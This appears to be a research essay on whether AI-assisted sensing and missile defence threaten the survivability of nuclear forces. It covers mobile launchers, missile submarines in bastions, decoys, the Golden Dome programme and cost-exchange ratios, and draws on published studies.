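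AI is most useful for identification, because no staff of analysts could examine every vehicle in a large country several times an hour. But launchers are so rare that even very good software would raise many false alarms. In a hypothetical country with 100 launchers and 300,000 heavy trucks, software that correctly flagged 99 percent of the launchers and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the trucks would list 99 launchers and 300 trucks. Cutting the error rate on trucks to 0.01 percent would leave only 30 trucks on the list, so better software could greatly reduce false alarms.

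A defender can make mobile missiles harder to find by building launchers that look like trucks. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile vehicle that looked identical from the outside to a common articulated truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Chinese launchers are more conspicuous, but they may be able to use many of the roads that trucks use. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) estimates from photographs that a DF-31 launcher with its missile weighs about 56 tonnes, just within the Chinese limit for standard roads. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) suggests that the later DF-31A and its launcher weigh about the same as the Russian SS-25, which is over 100 tons. At that weight, the launcher could use fewer roads, so an attacker would have fewer places to search.

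Even after finding a launcher, an attacker can lose track of it if contact breaks briefly. If the launcher enters a tunnel along with a similar truck, either vehicle that comes out could be the launcher. Five such mix-ups could leave as many as 32 candidates. Software might narrow them down by detecting which vehicle has an escort or stops at a known launch site, but it would have to be trained on those patterns before the crisis. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* says that any one kind of sensor is unlikely to be enough, and that progress will probably come from combining drones, satellites, hacked computers and human agents, with AI directing the search and merging the results.

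### Hitting the launcher before it moves

If a launcher can drive at speed v in any direction, then after time t it must be somewhere within an area of

π(vt)².

A mobile missile launcher moving at 40 km/h can travel 13.3 km in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 560 km². After five minutes the area is only 35 km². A delay four times as long makes the area 16 times as large.

The delay runs from the last good observation until the weapon arrives. Suppose the attacker needs 15 minutes to analyse the data and issue orders, and the missile takes another 20 to arrive. The area is then about 1,710 km². If AI cuts the 15 minutes to one, the area shrinks to about 620 km². Even instant analysis would leave about 560 km² because of the flight time. Fetter and Sankaran give flight times of 20 to 40 minutes for long-range ballistic missiles. Li assumes 14 minutes for a missile fired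 from a submarine 4,000 km away, and that flight time alone gives about 270 km².

An attacker could cover the whole area with warheads. If each one destroys any launcher within 3 km, again an invented figure, covering 560 km² takes at least 20. But if the launcher has to stay on a single road, it must be somewhere along a 27 km stretch, and five would be enough. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attacker would need between several and a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can use several roads or drive across country. At 20 warheads per launcher, attacking 100 launchers would take 2,000, more than the United States deploys. At five each, it would take 500. The local terrain may therefore matter as much as sensor quality.

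Sending new coordinates to a missile in flight would save many of those warheads. The United States has not built its nuclear missiles to receive new coordinates in flight, because an enemy might interfere with the signal and perhaps divert the warhead. Ballistic missile warheads also cannot steer once the missile has released them, about ten minutes after launch.

The United States would also need time before launch to retarget its missiles and process surveillance data. Long and Green cite a 1988 analysis in which new procedures cut the time needed to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes, and the Air Force has since upgraded the system twice. In the 2017 Inside Science article, nonproliferation specialist Jeffrey Lewis questioned whether the United States could reliably merge so much surveillance data and get it to the right people in time. AI has improved a great deal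 since then, so his objection is probably weaker now than the one about flight time.

### Countermeasures to radar

Thomas MacDonald studied this whole process for radar satellites in his doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*. He simulated groups of satellites and their chances of detecting launchers, modelled how uncertain an attacker would be about each launcher's position, and planned strikes on a peer and on a weaker opponent. Tracking the launchers took 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. With 50 satellites, each would cost several billion dollars, so the total could fall sharply if small satellites could do the job or if AI made satellites cheaper to develop.

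Lower costs would not answer MacDonald's main objection, that the defender has countermeasures that are cheap or already available. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argued that other scholars implicitly assume crews will operate their launchers badly. He thinks simple changes in how crews operate would keep the launchers safe today, and that technical countermeasures could do so into the near future. Fetter and Sankaran mention jamming and radar-absorbing materials, for example. MacDonald's argument seems strong for a competent defender, but whether actual crews are that careful depends on training and discipline, which a simulation cannot measure.

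Li's conclusion about China was more mixed. He assumed that about 20 DF-31 launchers would already be moving when the United States fired, but found that it had enough warheads to destroy them all if it knew where they were at the start. He doubted, though, that the space radar then planned could track them if China occasionally moved them to new hiding places in peacetime. Wu Riqiang, another Chinese scholar, modelled how China's arsenal would have fared against first strikes in past years in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), and found that its ability to retaliate had improved but was far from assured.

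Warhead numbers have since shifted in China's favour. Li counted about 3,070 American warheads on submarines and land-based missiles. The United States now deploys 1,770 in total, while China has about 288 for its mobile launchers, some of them on shorter-range missiles. A barrage that was feasible against 20 launchers may not be feasible against the present force, even if the United States knew where every launcher was.

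North Korea is in a worse position because it is small. Lieber and Press mapped how well sensors could cover its roads and found its launchers badly exposed. Ludvik notes that, by their own admission in a footnote, these results do not apply directly to much bigger countries such as Russia and China. The premise that sensors can expose mobile launchers is therefore more convincing for small states than for Russia and China, the two largest operators of such launchers.

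Mobility also protects launchers only if they have left their bases, because an attacker knows where the bases are. Fetter and Sankaran worry that satellites could reveal preparations to leave and tempt a rival to strike first. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and that doing so in a crisis could provoke the attack it was meant to guard against.

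### AI and deception

AI can also help the side that is hiding, as Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Fetter and Sankaran think generative AI could produce false radio traffic that is hard to distinguish from real traffic, and that a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each authentic one. The Foreign Policy Research Institute expects doctored images, voices and messages that give false information about missiles' locations and readiness. If each of 100 launchers had nine convincing decoys, an attacker assigning five warheads to each target would need 5,000 warheads instead of 500.

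A decoy missile launcher has to look like a real one on every sensor the attacker is using. A transmitter in an empty field might emit the same radio signals as a launcher, but a radar image would show no vehicle. A dummy vehicle might have the right shape but be too light to shake the ground as a real launcher does, and a buried sensor could detect the difference. Decoys therefore become more expensive as the attacker compares more kinds of data.

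Press argues that AI will get harder to fool as it trains on more data about launchers and submarines. That is probably true of countermeasures it has trained on. But as Fetter and Sankaran note, states may not practise with their full set of countermeasures in peacetime, so an attacker might face some of them for the first time in a nuclear war, with no chance to retrain its software after a mistake. Likewise, the defender cannot be sure that its decoys work against sensors it has never seen. Press says even sceptics of AI accept that operators of nuclear forces will become less confident that those forces can survive.

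### What American intelligence could already do

Long and Green think outside experts have often underrated American intelligence. In the 1950s most RAND analysts believed that the United States could not locate Soviet bomber bases, but American officials had debriefed more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union and were using their reports to choose targets. Andrew Marshall, a RAND analyst who knew about this work, noted in 1960 that Soviet crews needed six to eight hours just to load their aircraft, and called the bombers "sitting ducks". Such slow loading counts against MacDonald's assumption that a nuclear state will operate its forces well.

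Mobile missiles were harder to target. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to find and attack such weapons. Long and Green describe how intercepted radio signals could have helped. Comparing a signal's arrival at several satellites would locate a launcher only to within several kilometres. Reading the messages could locate it much more precisely, because a crew might report reaching a numbered site that analysts had already mapped. An SS-25 also travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, all of which may use radios.

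How well this worked remains secret. Censors have blacked out the two pages on the hunt for mobile missiles in a declassified history of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. Long and Green rely partly on a Russian officer who was citing Western press reports. They make a good case that the United States had some success, but not that it could have destroyed the whole force. According to the agency's history, the required standard was the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the missiles. Meeting that standard could have left a quarter to half of them able to retaliate.

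People who doubt that mobile missiles can be found and destroyed often cite the 1991 Gulf War, when American aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a single confirmed kill. Long and Green call the comparison misleading. The United States had not studied the Scud force beforehand and was hunting it with conventional bombs, which have to land much closer to their targets than nuclear warheads do. Iraqi crews also avoided radio and took their orders by landline or courier, which Long and Green think is too slow and insecure for nuclear forces. They may be right, but a government that feared for its launchers might accept slower orders to keep them hidden.

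Long and Green also object that Li considered only space radar. The United States has since developed stealthy drones that can watch an area for hours, faster ways of combining intercepted signals, and ground sensors small enough to disguise as rocks. These could defeat some of the countermeasures that work against satellites, but the drones and ground sensors must first get into the target country. That is easier in North Korea than in Russia or China, which have much stronger air defences.

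Public evidence is not enough to determine how many launchers the United States could find today. Press says that only a few Pentagon offices can measure the balance precisely, and that even Russia and China are probably unsure how survivable their forces are. He recommends that governments deploy both hardened and mobile weapons, partly because finding mobile launchers may take time, and an attack that starts with those launchers could warn silo crews.

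## Survivability of missile submarines

A government that doubts its silos and mobile launchers would survive an attack can move more of its warheads to sea. Satellites can photograph a missile submarine in port, but once it dives, an attacker needs sensors that work through water. The published evidence mostly suggests that submarines will still be able to hide, although a growing number of analysts over the past decade have predicted that AI, drones and new sensors will make the oceans "transparent". That evidence covers the physics of detection better than it covers navies' secret capabilities.

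### Sound in the sea

According to *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), radar and other electromagnetic waves penetrate water only a few centimetres to about 100 metres, whereas sound can travel tens, hundreds or sometimes thousands of kilometres. Navies therefore hunt submarines mainly with sonar. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller, while active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo.

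The range of passive sonar depends on how loud the submarine is, how noisy the sea is and how much the sound fades as it travels. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reports Chinese estimates for the Miyako Strait, a 250 km gap between Japanese islands that Chinese submarines use to reach the Pacific. A string of underwater microphones towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 km and a fast one at 3 to 49 km. A large array on the seabed would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 km and a fast one at 50 to 90 km. The figures for slow submarines matter more because missile submarines rarely need to move fast.

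Conditions also vary widely within a single sea. Background noise in the deep part of the South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Near the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change in direction can make arriving sound 100 to 1,000 times weaker.

Submarines have also become quieter. The newest Russian ones are probably nearly as quiet as American ones. Chinese ones are noisier, but in 2018 a retired US Navy intelligence officer told Congress that they were not loud enough for the United States to be sure of finding them in a crisis.

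Warming may shorten sonar ranges further. *Climate Change and Military Power* compares simulated sound propagation in 1970–1999 and 2070–2099. In the later period, detection is much harder in the Atlantic beyond the Bay of Biscay and moderately harder in the Greenland Sea, the Sea of Japan and the Philippine Sea, but changes little near Tenerife or in the South China Sea. The simulations cover only how sound fades with distance, not background noise, which may also change.

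### Open ocean and defended waters

American missile submarines patrol alone in the open Atlantic and Pacific. Russia and China keep theirs closer to home, in defended waters that strategists call bastions. They do this because their submarines are easier to detect and would have to pass close to American allies to reach the open ocean. Russia's bastions are probably in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China's are probably in the South China and Yellow Seas.

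Longer-range missiles make it easier for submarines to stay in a bastion. In *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, compare China's JL-3 missile with the older JL-2. The JL-2 has a range of about 7,000 km and posed little direct threat to American territory from the South China Sea. The JL-3 can fly more than 10,000 km, enough to reach much of the American west coast from the Bohai Sea, between China and Korea.

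Stefanick estimates how long the United States would need to search a bastion of 3 million km². He assumes that five missile submarines each patrol their own region of 600,000 km², and that two American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, search each region. Each attack submarine moves at 10 km/h and detects everything within 10 km, so it sweeps 200 km² an hour. Two of them would cover the region in 63 days and would be certain to find a stationary target. But a moving target may enter water they have already searched, so the chance of finding it within t days is roughly

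1 − e^(−t/63).

This reaches 95 percent after about 180 days, when the chance of having found all five is 77 percent. After 60 days that chance is only about 10 percent.

Even these figures are too favourable to the attacker, because Stefanick assumes that the attacker knows the boundaries of each region, gets no false alarms and meets no resistance. For a disarming strike, the attack submarines would also have to keep following every target they had found until they found the last one. The United States had 50 attack submarines in 2022, so assigning ten to Russia and ten to China would occupy two-fifths of the fleet when the navy also needed it to fight the war. American patrol areas are about ten times as large as a bastion, so a similar search for American submarines would take about five years.

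As with missiles on land, a small force is less protected than a large one. Britain keeps only one missile submarine at sea, so an adversary with a 10 percent chance of secretly following any given submarine would have a 10 percent chance of following Britain's entire force at sea.

In a bastion, the defender may also detect the attack submarine first. If an attack submarine has a 1 percent chance each day of finding its target and a 4 percent chance of coming within range of a defender's sensor, the defender will detect it first about 4/(4 + 1) = 80 percent of the time. The defender can raise that figure by adding sensors. If the attack submarine is already following its target, the target can lead it over a sensor so that the defender detects it.

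Stefanick concludes that new technology will probably protect missile submarines more than it threatens them. A country can install and maintain sensors, drones and mines more easily near home than in an adversary's waters, and its aircraft can quickly follow up a detection near home. This seems right as long as the defender controls the air and the sea surface, which it might not in a long war. Stefanick also accepts that the safety of Russian and Chinese missile submarines depends partly on how many attack submarines the United States sends after them early in a crisis. Even attack submarines sent into Russian or Chinese home waters to fight a conventional war could threaten the missile submarines there, and so risk nuclear escalation.

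### False alarms and AI

Suppose 10 submarines are hiding in 10 million km² of ocean, which a navy divides into 100,000 cells of 10 km by 10 km. Its software detects 90 percent of the submarines but also falsely reports a submarine in 1 percent of the empty cells. It will report nine real submarines and about 1,000 false ones, so each report has less than a 1 percent chance of being right.

Repeated looks remove most false contacts if the errors are independent. If the navy keeps only cells that produce a report twice, about eight real contacts and ten false ones remain. After a third look, about seven real contacts and almost no false ones remain.

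In practice, a fishing boat or a decoy may cause the same error every time. If 100 such objects were present, further looks with the same sensor might never rule them out. Submarines also move between looks. If a submarine could have reached any of nine cells by the second look, the software has to accept a report from any of them as confirmation, and about 86 false contacts remain instead of ten. A second kind of sensor can catch errors that the first one repeats. A whale won't set off a magnetic detector, but the detector works only at close range, so an aircraft might have to visit each of 1,000 contacts before the submarines moved on.

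Stricter software would raise fewer false alarms but miss more submarines. AI can improve this trade-off, as it can in the search for mobile launchers among trucks.

Sanchez finds in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026) that, of the technologies he examined, only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection. He expects the gains to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. In a 2025 seminar on the same research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he said that quantum and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the factors that now limit detection, and that lasers and space-based sensors would need advances far beyond what looks plausible.

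Stefanick gives some reasons to expect only gradual gains from AI in detecting submarines. Neural networks seem to work best in sonar when engineers combine them with knowledge of ocean physics, and published systems still do worse as the submarine's signal gets weaker relative to the noise. Too many false contacts can also make tracking software fail, even with unlimited computing power. A defender has better training data because its fixed sensors record the same waters continuously and it knows where many of the ships are. AI might also produce more convincing decoys, although playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker already works fairly well.

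Sanchez bases his view of AI on unclassified research, which may lag behind what navies have. AI is also improving quickly, and it could make submarines much easier to detect if existing sonar recordings contain submarine sounds that today's software misses, but nobody outside the navies can say how often that happens.

### Other ways to detect a submarine

Active sonar has become more important as submarines have become quieter, because it does not depend on the noise they make. Its main weakness is that a submarine can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the operator can detect the echo, which gives the submarine time to leave. Navies can partly overcome this by placing silent receivers away from the source. This suits a defender, which can fill its own waters with equipment and does not mind revealing the source. But in the Yellow Sea, one type of active sonar typically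 has a range of only 3.5 to 5 km, so covering an ocean this way would take a very large number of devices.

Magnetic sensors detect the slight distortion that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion falls with the cube of distance, so a sensor ten times as sensitive has only slightly more than twice the range (∛10 ≈ 2.15), as Coy (2025) explains in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*. Stefanick puts the present range at about 1 km. Some people claim 6 km for quantum magnetometers, which use quantum effects to measure magnetic fields more precisely. That would take 6³ = 216 times the sensitivity. Even then, an aircraft would search a strip only 12 km wide and would still have to distinguish submarines from natural magnetic noise. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* cites a US intelligence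 assessment that China and Russia are investing in these sensors, so their governments may see more promise in them than Coy does.

Satellite radar cannot reach a deep submarine, but it might detect the effects of the submarine's wake on the surface. American and Soviet scientists began studying this in the 1970s. In both Chinese simulations and published American work, the chance of detection drops sharply if the submarine is slow or deep, or if the wind is strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually slow and deep. Larger satellite constellations could observe an area more often, but they would still have to pick out the same faint signal each time.

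Lasers penetrate clear water better than radar does, but they cannot penetrate thick cloud. On average, clouds cover 50 to nearly 80 percent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, depending on the season. Interest in using lasers to detect submarines grew when Chinese scientists proposed Guanlan, a research satellite that would use a laser to study the upper ocean. Stefanick calculates that a satellite moving at 7 km per second would need about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a hull 10 metres wide three times. At a minimum of one joule per pulse, the laser would need about 2 kilowatts, compared with around 10 kilowatts for the least powerful laser weapons. Any other object 10 metres across would produce a false contact.

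Underwater drones could carry sensors close to a submarine, but not for long. A Chinese study estimated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h, which would take about 12 days. Missile submarines stay at sea much longer, so drones would have to follow them in relays. Stefanick assumes that a drone could call a replacement from 10 km away, which he considers generous because the submarine might detect the signal. At that spacing, covering 10 million km² would take about 100,000 drones, plus others in transit or under repair. If drones could signal over 100 km without being detected, the same area would need only about 1,000.

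The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that drones will eventually be able to track American missile submarines. It points out that developers are working on better engines, batteries and sonar, and that submarines have trouble detecting small, slow drones. Better batteries would help drones operate for longer, but would not let them signal over longer distances without revealing their position.

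### Forecasts of transparent oceans

Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, a mostly Australian group, reached the opposite conclusion from Stefanick and Sanchez. In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), they judge that the oceans are likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s. They imagine a dense network of sensors from the seabed to space that would look for sound, magnetism, chemical traces and particles from a submarine's reactor. They expect countermeasures to reduce the chance of detection only from "very likely" to "likely".

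They estimated how strongly progress in one field would drive progress in another, added opinions drawn from a sample of technical papers, and used software developed for intelligence analysts to combine the two. They did not calculate the range of any sensor. Of the 13 links in their model, 12 push towards transparency, each with a strength of 75 or 90 percent. The only link pushing the other way, for countermeasures, has a strength of 75 percent. With these inputs, the model was unlikely to produce any other result.

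Their definition of transparency also requires only detecting a submarine, which is much easier than tracking a whole fleet. Suppose tracking a fleet requires breakthroughs in sensors, batteries, communications, computing and integrating all four. If each of these five breakthroughs has an independent 75 percent chance of arriving by the 2050s, the chance of having them all by then is only about 24 percent. That chance would be higher if rapid progress in AI research helped deliver several of them together.

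Bradbury and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that nobody can predict science and technology in detail more than about a decade ahead, while the next generation of missile submarines will enter service in the 2030s and beyond. This should reduce confidence in their own forecast and in Stefanick's forecast that American submarines will remain "essentially invulnerable" at sea for at least 20 years.

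According to Asia Times, David Stupples of City St George's, University of London, thinks the oceans could become transparent sooner, in the mid-2030s, much as radar made aircraft visible in the early twentieth century. He expects AI to predict where submarines will go, and compares this to the development of weather forecasting. The comparison is weak because a submarine captain can change course to defeat a prediction.

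Chinese researchers have made more specific claims. Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* reports on a 2025 study led by Meng Hao, an engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute. The proposed system would combine data from sonar buoys dropped by helicopters, underwater sensors, radar and measurements of the water. According to the study, a submarine would have only a 5 percent chance of escape.

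Black and Kaushal point out that the 5 percent figure comes from a simulation with several layers of linked sensors, and that such a system would probably also need a lot of data on the target submarines. They think it would work mainly in waters China already controls or in narrow straits. It would therefore mostly threaten American attack submarines near China, and might make Chinese missile submarines safer.

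But in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe wider Chinese plans for a five-layer network, from the seabed to space, across the western Pacific. If China extended the network far enough east, it could start to cover American patrol areas, though the sensors there would be harder for China to protect from jamming and attack.

### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

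The United States tracked Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. It began placing microphones on the seabed in the 1950s, and its attack submarines could follow the Soviet submarines from port, which avoided the long random search in Stefanick's calculation. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, later said that the navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were". He said that an American attack submarine was following each one at sea, and that he was confident the navy could seriously damage the force at short notice.

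Nobody tested that confidence in war, and Jeremiah's account does not show that American crews could have sunk every Soviet missile submarine before any submarine fired. The Soviet navy also knew of American proposals to follow its submarines, and it protected them in bastions, although the US Maritime Strategy of 1986 called for attacking them there too.

American success depended on attack submarines that were much quieter than their targets and fast enough to follow them without being heard. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance, so the pursuer has to manoeuvre to work out where its target is. A pursuer that is neither quieter nor faster than its target cannot keep track of it reliably for long. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China. The United States also had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic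 and Pacific in 1985, nearly twice as many as in 2022, and did not then expect to fight a major war against China.

Jeremiah's account appeared in a journal in 2005, well after the Cold War ended. If a navy had a similar lead today, the public might not learn of it for many years. Sanchez relied on unclassified research, and the Pentagon reviewed Stefanick's article before publication, so neither work would be likely to reveal such a lead.

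## Missile defence against a weakened retaliation

Warheads that survive a first strike still have to get past the attacker's missile defences. Today's defences could not stop a full Russian or Chinese attack, but they would have far fewer warheads to stop if a first strike had already destroyed most of the arsenal. Suppose one state has 500 warheads and its rival has 100 interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of destroying its target. If the state fires all its warheads, the interceptors stop about 70 and about 430 arrive. If a first strike leaves only 50 warheads, the rival can fire two interceptors at each. The chance that both miss is 0.3² = 9 percent, so only four or five warheads arrive.

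Russia and China therefore have reason to worry about defences that the United States says it is building against North Korea. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study that the physicist Laura Grego co-chaired, projects that American interceptors would far outnumber the missiles China had left after an American first strike. Most of those interceptors would be on navy ships that also have other missions, and they have been tested only once against a missile of intercontinental range, in favourable conditions. But Chinese planners cannot count on these limits lasting. A new weapon takes at least a decade to develop and must remain useful for at least another, so planners have to guess what defences will look like 20 years ahead, and they tend to assume the worst.

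The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that missile defence strengthens deterrence and gives leaders time and options in a crisis. That is plausible for a very small attack, since a president who expects interceptors to stop a single missile has less reason to act in haste. But the same confidence could make a first strike on a small arsenal more tempting.

### Boost, midcourse and terminal phases

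An intercontinental missile takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston, and a defence can try to stop it in three phases of its flight.

In the boost phase, a missile's engines burn for three to five minutes and produce a bright exhaust. The warheads and decoys are still on board, so one hit can stop them all. But an interceptor has to arrive within two to four minutes of the missile's launch, so it usually has to start within about 500 km of the intercept point. The American Physical Society calculates that interceptors off the North Korean coast could not reach the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 in time to protect Boston, even with no time spent deciding whether to fire. Launch sites deep inside Russia or China are even harder to reach, except from orbit.

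In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which leaves time for several attempts to intercept it. But with no air to slow light objects, a foil balloon follows the same path as a warhead.

The terminal phase lasts less than a minute, starting when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere. The air strips away light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so. Interceptors must be based close to the warhead's target, so each site can protect only a city or a base.

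The only system now defending the continental United States against long-range missiles intercepts them in midcourse. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California, and it hit its target in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024. Crews would fire four or five interceptors at each threatening object, so all 44 would cover about ten objects. If each shot had a 55 percent chance of hitting and failures were independent, four shots would all miss only 4 percent of the time, but interceptors with the same design flaw could all fail together. In 2016 work that the American Physical Society draws on, Grego describes how the Missile Defense Agency cut engineering work short to meet a presidential deadline of 2004 and relied on technology that often existed only as prototypes.

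In September 2022 the American Physical Society admitted that errors in the first version of its study made one novel interception plan look less effective than it was, according to The New York Times' *Physics Body Concedes Mistakes in Study of Missile Defense* (2022). The revised 2025 version considers only North Korean missiles, so its findings about numbers probably understate the difficulty of stopping a large Russian or Chinese attack.

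### Decoys

If each of the 50 surviving warheads in the example travels with ten decoys, the defence faces 550 objects, and firing twice at each would take 1,100 interceptors. With perfect discrimination, meaning the ability to tell warheads from everything else, the defence would need only 100. In both cases, four or five warheads would still arrive, and the chance of stopping all 50 would be less than 1 percent.

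AI could help a missile defence tell warheads from decoys by comparing how objects tumble and how they look on radar and infrared sensors. Suppose an attack contains 50 warheads and 500 decoys, and the defence fires two interceptors at each object it identifies as a warhead. If the software recognises 90 percent of the warheads and mistakes 10 percent of the decoys for warheads, the defence would fire at 45 warheads and 50 decoys. It would use 190 interceptors instead of the 1,100 needed to fire at every object. But the five warheads the software overlooked would all get through, along with about four that survived both shots.

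The main obstacle is a lack of good training data. The United States carried out only 20 intercept tests in 25 years, and as of 2021 none had included complex countermeasures. When testers did use decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to look for the difference. Simulated data could fill some of the gap, but only to the extent that the simulations match the countermeasures rivals have built.

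A rival can also make the data misleading. It could fly one kind of decoy in tests that American sensors record and keep another for war. The American Physical Society notes that a state could enclose the warhead in a balloon, and might be able to test this adequately indoors, where nobody else can observe it. It could also vary the shape and temperature of every object so that the software has no standard warhead signature to learn. As in the search for mobile launchers, the software may fail against a trick first used in war.

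The interceptor's own sensor is also limited, because it detects the objects only as points of light for about a minute and cannot resolve their shapes until a few seconds before impact. Nuclear explosions at high altitude could blind the radars and infrared sensors that the software depends on.

### Assigning interceptors and saving time

Better assignment of interceptors could help a great deal if discrimination worked. With 100 interceptors and 50 known warheads, the defence could fire one at each, see which 15 warheads remained, and then fire three at each of those. On average, 0.4 warheads would arrive, compared with 4.5 if it fired all the interceptors in pairs. Assigning the interceptors is easier than quickly confirming which warheads they have destroyed, which this "shoot-look-shoot" method also requires. The American system has never tested the method.

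AI could also save time in the boost phase by estimating a missile's path sooner. The American Physical Society mentions this possibility but says nobody has quantified it. By its estimates, stopping ten Hwasong-18 missiles launched together would take about 16,000 interceptors in orbit if they fired almost automatically, and about 36,000 if the system allowed 30 seconds for a decision. Software that saved those 30 seconds would therefore reduce the number needed by about 20,000, provided that it did not mistake a space launch for an attack.

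Interceptors in low orbit keep moving around the Earth, so at any given moment nearly all of them are too far from a given launch site to reach missiles fired from it. However, new interceptors replace those overhead about every 200 seconds, so missiles launched further apart than that would be much easier to stop than a salvo. This matters after a first strike, because surviving crews with damaged communications might not be able to fire together.

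### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome. In May he said it would cost $175 billion and take about three years. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has since raised the figure to $185 billion.

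The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) puts the cost of a system that broadly meets Trump's order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Enterprise Institute estimate of $3.6 trillion over the same period. These figures are not for one agreed design, and the Pentagon has not published what it intends to build. The Pentagon's own figure appears to cover a shorter period than the budget office's.

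Interceptors in orbit account for more than 60 percent of the budget office's total. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the office's description of the design, which has 7,800 interceptors so that it can engage ten missiles at once with two shots each. Only about one interceptor in 390 needs to be in range at a time. Each costs $22 million and lasts about five years, so the United States would need roughly 30,000 over 20 years. Launches make up less than 5 percent of this layer's cost, so cheaper rockets would save little. Most savings would have to come from cheaper satellites and interceptors, which AI might help engineers design.

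The programme's purpose is also unclear. SpaceWar quotes the 2026 National Defense Strategy as seeking options to defeat "large missile barrages". The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes the narrower aim of protecting against attacks by small hostile states and strikes on the national leadership. Protecting the leadership would make American retaliation more certain, which would improve stability in the narrow sense. But whatever the declared purpose, Moscow and Beijing will ask what the interceptors could do after an American first strike.

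*Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that lawmakers and analysts at a Senate hearing in September complained that they knew little about the system's technology. Senator Angus King concluded from the cost estimates that nationwide coverage was "not in the cards". Congress provided $24.4 billion last year, and the administration has requested $17.5 billion this year.

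Most of the new hardware is still some way from deployment. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons. The first flight demonstrations of orbital interceptors are planned for 2027 (Jamison, 2026, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*). A new ground-based interceptor passed two tests in the summer after an 18-month delay caused by motor problems (Novelly, 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*).

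The budget office thinks Russia and China could overwhelm its notional system with the missiles they already have, but they might still build more. Both were responding to American defences before Golden Dome. The Pentagon says China justifies decoys, jamming, glide vehicles and missiles with several warheads as ways to counter missile defence. China's new silos may have a similar purpose, although they would make a disarming strike harder even if the United States had no defences. President Putin has announced several weapons designed to get past American defences, including Sarmat, a large missile that can carry many warheads and decoys.

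### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is the amount a defender must spend to offset each extra dollar its rival spends on missiles. A ratio above one favours the rival. The American Physical Society estimates that adding a missile to a North Korean salvo would cost about $20 million, and that countering it with interceptors in orbit would cost roughly 1,000 times as much. Even if those interceptors became ten times cheaper, the ratio would still be about 100.

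The cost ratio between missile defence and missiles can favour the defender if a first strike would destroy most of the rival's missiles. Today's American ground-based interceptors cost about $70 million each, so firing two at a warhead costs $140 million, seven times the price of a $20 million missile carrying one warhead. But if a first strike would destroy 90 percent of the rival's missiles, the rival would have to buy ten, at a cost of $200 million, to have about one more left after the strike. The ratio of the defender's cost to the rival's then falls from 7 to 0.7.

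That figure leaves out the cost of the first strike. Attacking ten more silos with two warheads each takes 20 warheads. If each arrives on its own $20 million missile, the defender spends another $400 million and the ratio rises to 540/200 = 2.7. If each missile carries four warheads, the extra cost is $100 million and the ratio is 1.2. None of these figures include the cost of warheads, silos or crews.

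Decoys raise the cost ratio again. If the surviving warhead has ten decoys and the defender cannot tell them apart, 22 shots cost $1.54 billion, or 7.7 times what the rival spent, even without counting the first strike. The ratio therefore does not always favour the side with the missiles, but the exceptions require both a very effective first strike and the ability to tell warheads from decoys. These exceptions largely disappear if the rival puts its extra missiles on submarines that the first strike cannot find.

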